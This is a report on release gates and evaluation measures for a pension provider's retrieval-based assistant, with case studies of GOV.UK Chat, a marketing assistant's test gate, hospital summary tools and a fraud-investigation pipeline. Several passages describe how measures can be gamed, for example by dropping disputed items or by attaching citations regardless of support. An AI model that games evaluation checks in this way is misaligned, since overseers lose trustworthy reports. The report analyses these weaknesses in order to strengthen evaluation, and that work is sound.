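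Some assistants shorten the retrieved passages before the model reads them. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for claims that a check finds supported by the shortened text but not by the original. If a summary drops the words "if you joined before 2006", a claim that everyone can retire at 55 will match the summary. Reviewers should therefore check citations against the original document.

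Reviewer agreement is the easiest measure to improve, because the provider can drop the answers on which reviewers disagreed. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes excluding difficult items, or moving them to a separate set, as one of several established ways to handle disagreement. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three people labelled 150 pairs of examples. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Reporting only the first figure, which is about twice the second, would overstate how much the three agreed.

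Dropping disputed answers also makes the assistant look better than it is. The provider's reviewers disagreed on 32 answers, and adjudicators confirmed 18 of those as faulty. Excluding all 32 would make agreement perfect and lower the share of faulty answers from 12% to 8.2% (30 of 368). *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) similarly found that programs that detect offensive language did much worse on comments that had divided the human annotators. The provider should report how many answers it excluded and recalculate agreement and the share of faulty answers with them restored.

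### When one measure improves and another gets worse

Even a real improvement in one respect can make results worse in another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested changes to the instructions given to two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model was given 30 cases of three tasks: extracting details in a strict data format, answering from documents with citations, and following instructions, such as those on length. One change added general rules to each request, and another replaced the short standing instructions with a fuller set. The table shows the cases that Qwen 2.5 passed.

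| Task | Original instructions | General rules added | Fuller instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answers with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total out of 90 | 50 | 48 | 65 |

Under the general rules, the total barely changed but the citation score fell sharply. Anyone who saw only the total would have thought the fuller instructions were a clear success. The pattern was different for Llama 3, whose citation score rose from 19 to 22 under the general rules and fell to 16 under the fuller instructions, though differences this small could be chance.

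The measures in this study also have validity problems. The original extraction score was so low partly because the model wrapped its data in extra text, which the checking program rejected even if the details were right. The citation check looked for a citation marker and expected words, not whether the source supported the claim. Commey also wrote all the tasks, instructions and checks, and ran each case once. The results are therefore a reason to repeat every test after any change to the instructions, but they are weak evidence of how often larger models would suffer the same loss.

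### Testing whether scores predict harm

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) proposes to rank systems by predictive validity, the correlation between their ranks in a test and their ranks in new conditions. The provider could apply the same idea to its own releases. Suppose it has the following records for five earlier versions.

| Version | Faulty answers in the test | Confirmed losses per 100,000 answers in use |
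|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 3 |
| B | 9% | 2 |
| C | 12% | 4 |
| D | 14% | 9 |
| E | 17% | 7 |

The ranks differ by one place for every version except C. With *d* as the difference in rank, Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8

The correlation is encouraging, but with only five versions, one at least this high would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The records also cover only versions that the provider promoted, so it can learn that one of these was harmful but never that a version it blocked would have been safe.

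Comparing topics would give the provider more data. With 20 topics, it can check whether those with high error rates in the test also lead to more losses. But members notice some errors sooner than others, so complaints about transfers and forms may not be equally complete.

If the correlation is weak, the provider should look first at what the score leaves out. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) suggests that models with good benchmark results may disappoint in use because the benchmarks don't measure the size of errors, the variation between answers or the risk of catastrophic failure. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) adds that averages can hide failures that affect particular groups, such as novice users. For example, a member who doesn't know the word "commutation" may ask a much vaguer question than the experts who wrote the test did.

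### Fixed gates or judgement

Any of these measures can mislead, so the provider might prefer to have an experienced person read the results and decide, instead of applying fixed limits.

With fixed limits, two versions with the same results get the same decision whoever is on duty. Fixed limits also help staff resist pressure, because a manager who has promised a launch date can persuade a colleague but would have to break a written rule openly. They also leave an audit trail, and Naboulsi's study shows the value of this in research. Naboulsi registered the predictions and methods before querying any model and recorded every departure from them, so when one of the main predictions failed, readers could see that it had.

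A consistent rule also repeats its mistakes. A gate that allowed 6% of answers to be faulty would let through the assistant with 80 refusals every time. A team that can't argue with a fixed limit will also look for ways to lower the measured number, even if the answers don't improve. Companion measures make this harder, but each additional limit also blocks some good versions.

Anyone who read the 80 refusals would see the problem at once, and might also notice faults that nobody had measured. Commey argues that understanding why a case failed matters more than a single accuracy figure, and treats thresholds as starting points for each organisation to adjust.

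But people are easy to mislead too. In Liu and colleagues' study, raters found YouChat's answers the most useful of the four products, though its citations were the least accurate. An auditor also can't tell later whether the reason someone gave for promoting a version was the real one. People who favour judgement can reply that written reasons help, and that the provider can test its decision-makers. It could give two managers the results of past releases, with names and deadlines removed, and count how often they independently reach the same decision.

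The choice between a fixed limit and judgement depends largely on whether the pension provider is more likely to release a bad version because its numbers look good or to excuse a version whose numbers look bad. For critical errors, the provider should keep a fixed limit, because members may never recover their losses and few benefits would justify the risk. Judgement is more useful for stopping a version that has passed than for excusing one that has failed. A new product needs more judgement, because nobody yet knows whether its limits predict harm. Even when the provider has years of records, someone should read a random sample of answers and refusals before each release, since engineers may have found a shortcut that none of the companion measures covers.

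## What organisations have done and what was found in use

Few organisations have published a complete release process that a pension provider could copy. The British government has published accuracy scores for its chatbot but no threshold for release. The developer of a marketing assistant published five thresholds but tested the assistant only before launch. Hospitals have published more about errors in AI-generated text that their staff used.

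### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government services such as tax, benefits and visas. Like the pension assistant, it searches documents, in this case the guidance on the British government's website, and a language model then writes the answer. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging it.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
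| Groundedness | The answer keeps strictly to the government content that the search found |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and Chat handles out-of-scope questions correctly |
| Factual accuracy | Government sources confirm every fact |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent |
| Reputational safety | The risk of inappropriate or inaccurate text is low |

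Subject experts and LLM judges mark GOV.UK Chat's answers, and a monitoring system flags possible problems in live conversations for people to review. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) gives the results of two public pilots.

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
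| What staff reviewed | 419 conversations and 1,084 pairs of questions and answers | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, and Chat now answers 88% of in-scope questions. The Government Digital Service does not say whether the two accuracy figures come from the same questions, so some of the improvement could be due to a change in the test. It also does not say which sample produced the 90%. If it was the app sample, the margin of error is less than 2 percentage points.

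The accuracy and answer rates can be combined if both refer to the same questions and the 90% accuracy rate covers only the questions Chat answered. Of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 would then receive an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 no answer.

Those nine inaccurate answers would not all contain hallucinations. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published government content, and inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question. Chat also gives partial answers on purpose when the guidance doesn't fully cover a question. A partial answer may then be the best one available, but it is unclear whether assessors mark it as inaccurate.

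Neither post gives a numerical limit for release or breaks errors down by severity, so an answer that leaves out a condition for claiming a benefit could count the same as one that leaves out a phone number. The Government Digital Service says each round of changes should improve at least one criterion without making any other worse. Spotify's rule is similar but allows a margin for some measures. Without a margin, chance alone would block most changes. If a change improved one criterion and the other five scores moved up or down at random, at least one would fall 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

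In March 2026 the Government Digital Service announced that it would open Chat to all users of the GOV.UK app and, later in the year, start testing ways to offer it across the website. Its *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) now mentions Chat as part of the app. There was no published accuracy limit, so outsiders cannot tell what level would have delayed the release.

The pilots also showed problems that an accuracy score would not measure. Some people on the website received no answer because of how they had worded their question, so the developers changed Chat to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Others wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, which Chat doesn't offer.

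Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster ones. Showing each answer as the model writes it would help, but the developers would first have to redesign some of the safety checks. One of these checks validates the model's response, which is harder once the user has started reading it.

In a survey of app users, 73% found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses that Government Digital Service analysed from the app pilot. If they come from those responses, the margin of error for the 73% is about 13 points. The safety checks blocked all 508 recorded attempts to trick Chat into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, but the count would not include successful attempts that nobody recognised.

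The Government Digital Service says that Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but its post gives no figures for the comparison. Commenters questioned the environmental impact and the choice of a commercial model over an open one. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, replied that the team had also tested open-source models and chosen the most accurate option that was fast enough.

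The developers do not make fixes aimed at specific questions, because Chat has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. This rule also makes it harder to raise the score by correcting only the questions in the test, and it would suit the pension provider.

### The marketing assistant's 38 test runs

Maiorano's gate applied five limits to a marketing assistant. A program ran the tests and calculated the scores whenever developers merged a change into the main version.

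| Measure | Limit | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests completed without a detected fault | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Follow-up research questions that kept the context | At least 90% | 100% in every run |
| Response time that 95% of answers stay within | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Evidence coverage | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

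The gate promoted a version that met every limit and held one that narrowly missed a limit. It rejected a version if any score fell below 70% of its limit (56% for evidence coverage). Over the four weeks, it promoted 36 runs, rejected two and held none.

Both rejections came in the first two runs, when evidence coverage was 50%. Every test in those runs finished without any other detected fault, so the gate would have promoted both runs if it had not measured evidence coverage. Coverage was 100% by the third run, so the two rejections may reflect a single fault that the developers then fixed, which would be weaker evidence than two unrelated failures.

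Maiorano concludes that evidence coverage was the best measure for detecting severe failures, defined as runs that the full gate had rejected. By that definition, the full gate could not have promoted a severe failure. Removing a measure from the gate shows which limit caused a rejection, but not whether users would have been worse off with the rejected version.

The measure was the share of answers with a citation or source label, among those that needed outside evidence. It did not check whether the source supported the answer, so an assistant that attached the same irrelevant page to every answer would score 100%. Maiorano acknowledges that developers could game the measure and suggests that, for legal work, evaluators also check whether the sources support the answers. The measure may also have been based on few questions, since the 86% coverage in two later runs would fit six answers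 out of seven.

The safety score was even less useful to the developers for comparing versions, because it changed only when the number of questions changed. It was 97% in every run of 59 or 86 questions, 98% in every run of 88 and 96% in every run of 106. Perhaps the answers to the same few questions failed every time.

### What people thought of the gate's verdicts

Maiorano then had two people and an LLM judge mark 60 answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. The gate had failed 20 of these answers and passed 40. The reviewers' counts in the table are calculated from the published agreement and kappa values.

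| | Rejected, of the 20 the gate failed | Rejected, of the 40 it passed | Kappa with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 7 | 9 | 0.13 |
| Stricter reviewer | 6 | 6 | 0.17 |
| More lenient reviewer | 2 | 4 | 0.00 |

The lenient reviewer rejected 10% of the answers that passed the gate and 10% of those that failed it, so the gate's verdict did not predict that reviewer's decisions. The two reviewers agreed on 50 of the 60 answers (kappa 0.36), but only four of those agreements were rejections.

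Of the 20 answers the gate had failed, 16 were too slow, and the other four had faults in how the system routed the question or recorded the result. Someone who reads only the text can't see any of these problems, so the low kappa between the judge and the gate is not evidence that either was wrong. Maiorano reasonably concludes that the two detect different things.

More worryingly, the judge rejected nine answers that the gate had passed. Their faults included text that stopped too early, invented product features, stock replies to specific questions and the wrong language. By the gate's count, an average of 97.9% of tests were free of faults. If the 60 answers were typical, only about 77% of all answers would satisfy the judge, below the gate's limit of 80%. About 85% would satisfy the stricter reviewer and 90% the lenient one. These estimates are rough because 40 answers is a small number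 and the sample was not designed to match the test's mix of questions.

None of the 20 failed answers had failed for lack of evidence, so the comparison with people did not test the evidence measure, the only one that had ever caused a rejection. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may also have scored the answers too generously because it came from the same family as the assistant's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

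No version that the gate promoted failed in a later run, but this result again relies on the gate's own measures. The study ended before the assistant had any outside users, so it provides no evidence about whether the assistant causes harm in use.

Each additional test question took about six seconds to run. At that speed, the 600 questions that the pension provider needs to show a critical error rate below 0.5% would take about an hour, though people would need much longer to read the answers.

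### Summaries inside hospital records

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises a patient's notes inside the hospital's electronic records system. The researchers collected 706 of its summaries from a group of seven hospitals and built an AI detector that split each one into short claims and looked for hallucinations.

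The detector was developed on 30 summaries and compared with physicians' judgements on another five, which contained 295 claims. The detector and the physicians disagreed on nine of these claims. On the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims. The average summary therefore had about 60 claims, of which the detector flagged about seven.

If 12% of the claims were hallucinations, a detector that never flagged anything would have reached about 88% agreement, so 97% is less impressive than it sounds. The nine disagreements also leave considerable doubt about the hallucination rate. Assuming the five summaries were typical, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% (if all nine were false alarms) to about 15% (if all nine were missed hallucinations).

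Yesil Science reports no severity grades, so the errors behind its 11.79% figure could be mostly dangerous or mostly trivial. It also reports no limit for acceptable use and no decision to keep or withdraw the tool. The figure is not comparable with the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found in clinical notes, because they counted sentences and tested a tool that worked from a single consultation.

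The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, but a long hospital record can contain many notes that repeat each other or are unrelated to the current illness. To find out whether the tool leaves out anything important, physicians would have to list the facts each summary should contain, as the pension provider's experts do for answers.

When the researchers regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. This figure is low partly because the summaries are long. If each of 60 claims had an independent 1.6% chance of changing, only 38% of the new summaries would match the originals in every claim. Small changes can still matter in medicine, so an evaluator should generate several summaries for the same patient.

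Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little checking.

### Harm and errors in other hospital pilots

In a Stanford pilot of AI-written hospital discharge summaries, physicians used the AI text in 57% of 384 discharges and gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They reported missing information in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and made-up content in 2%, according to the medical information service epocrates. They rated 88% as having no potential for harm and one summary as likely to cause moderate harm. None received a rating of severe harm or death.

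This tool's 2% rate can't be compared directly with the 11.79% for Epic IP Insights, because the first is a share of summaries and the second is a share of claims. With 60 claims per summary, a rate of 11.79% would put an error in almost every summary unless the errors were heavily concentrated in some summaries. The Stanford physicians also counted inaccuracies separately from hallucinations, and many of these would be hallucinations under the pension provider's definition. They may have missed errors too, since they were reading the summaries as part of their daily work.

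The technology publisher TechTarget reports that the rating of moderate harm led to an immediate review by two independent investigators, who decided that the instruction posed no risk. Such a prompt review is sensible for patient safety, but if only high ratings trigger one, the reviews can only lower the measured harm. The investigators would also need to check some of the 88 summaries rated harmless. Even if every rating was right, finding no severe cases in 100 summaries shows only that the rate of severe harm is below about 3%.

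In a pilot covering 100 admissions at NYU Langone, residents (doctors in training) edited AI-generated summaries less than physician-written ones. Senior physicians nevertheless found more inaccuracies in the AI versions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The residents may have edited less because they trusted the polished text too much (automation bias). NYU Langone later added links to the source notes to make the summaries easier for doctors to check.

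The pension provider should be equally wary of using complaints or corrections as its measure of quality. A fluent answer may attract few corrections because nobody notices its errors.

A Dutch academic hospital compared 292 AI-generated discharge summaries with physicians' versions for the same patients. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports high reviewer agreement on the overall score (Gwet's AC2 of 0.866). AC2 extends AC1 to ordered grades and has the same weakness when most summaries receive similar scores.

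The choice of cases also matters. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients during the week of the study, but only 300 had a finished letter from a physician to compare with. The researchers then excluded eight cases, six of them because the tool had failed to produce a summary. Leaving out those six failures is reasonable when comparing the quality of texts, but a hospital making a release decision would need to count them, because a doctor who receives no summary has to write one.

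### A gate for fraud investigations

*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) describes a six-stage release gate for language models that help banks investigate fraud and money laundering. The models read transactions and policy rules, then produce risk labels or short reports for investigators.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Adjudication by investigators | Experts settle the correct output for a sample of cases |
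| Fixed checks | A program checks the format, required fields, permitted labels and presence of evidence citations |
| Reference scores | A program compares the output with a reference answer |
| LLM judges | Several judges score the output against a rubric that investigators wrote |
| Decision | The organisation promotes the version or returns to the previous one |
| Monitoring | The new version runs unseen beside the old one, or handles a small share of real cases |

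The cheaper checks run first, so nobody pays several judges to assess the reasoning in an output with an invalid format. But the check for evidence citations has the same weakness as the marketing assistant's check, because it tests only whether citations are present.

Some reference scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, measure how many words or phrases the output shares with the reference answer. They would give "You must give one month's notice" a fairly high score against "You must give three months' notice", although a member who followed the first answer would miss her deadline. They suit outputs with fixed wording better than answers in which one number matters most.

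The design includes more careful checks on the automated judges. Before a judge can influence a release, developers compare its verdicts with human labels and test whether those verdicts change when they swap the order of answers, hide the models' names or change the length of the text. They also test the judge on damaged scans and rare types of crime. If the judges disagree or have low confidence, a person decides the case, and the developers add it to the reference set. Because these cases are unusually difficult, the set can't replace a random sample.

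Naik and colleagues apply the gate to changes made to increase speed, as well as to new models and instructions. In their tests on artificial transaction data, such changes raised the number of requests processed from about 650 an hour to 3,600. Some of the settings they changed, such as the maximum output length, could cut an answer short. A pension provider that limits the length of answers to save money should therefore repeat its tests, even if the model and documents stay the same.

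The gate's description includes no numerical limits, and the results concern speed on artificial data. The gate is therefore a useful list of checks, but there is no evidence yet of how many bad versions it would stop or how many good ones it would delay.

### The leading AI laboratories

Laboratories sometimes hold models back. In 2019, for example, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 and released smaller versions in stages. Its stated reason was concern about malicious use, not that the model's hallucination rate exceeded a limit.

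It is unclear whether any leading laboratory has a fixed hallucination limit for release. Without one, readers can't tell from the hallucination rates in a system card what result would have stopped the model's release.

Even if a laboratory published such a limit, a pension provider considering a new model could not rely on the laboratory's decision to release it, because the laboratory would not have tested the model on questions about that provider's scheme.
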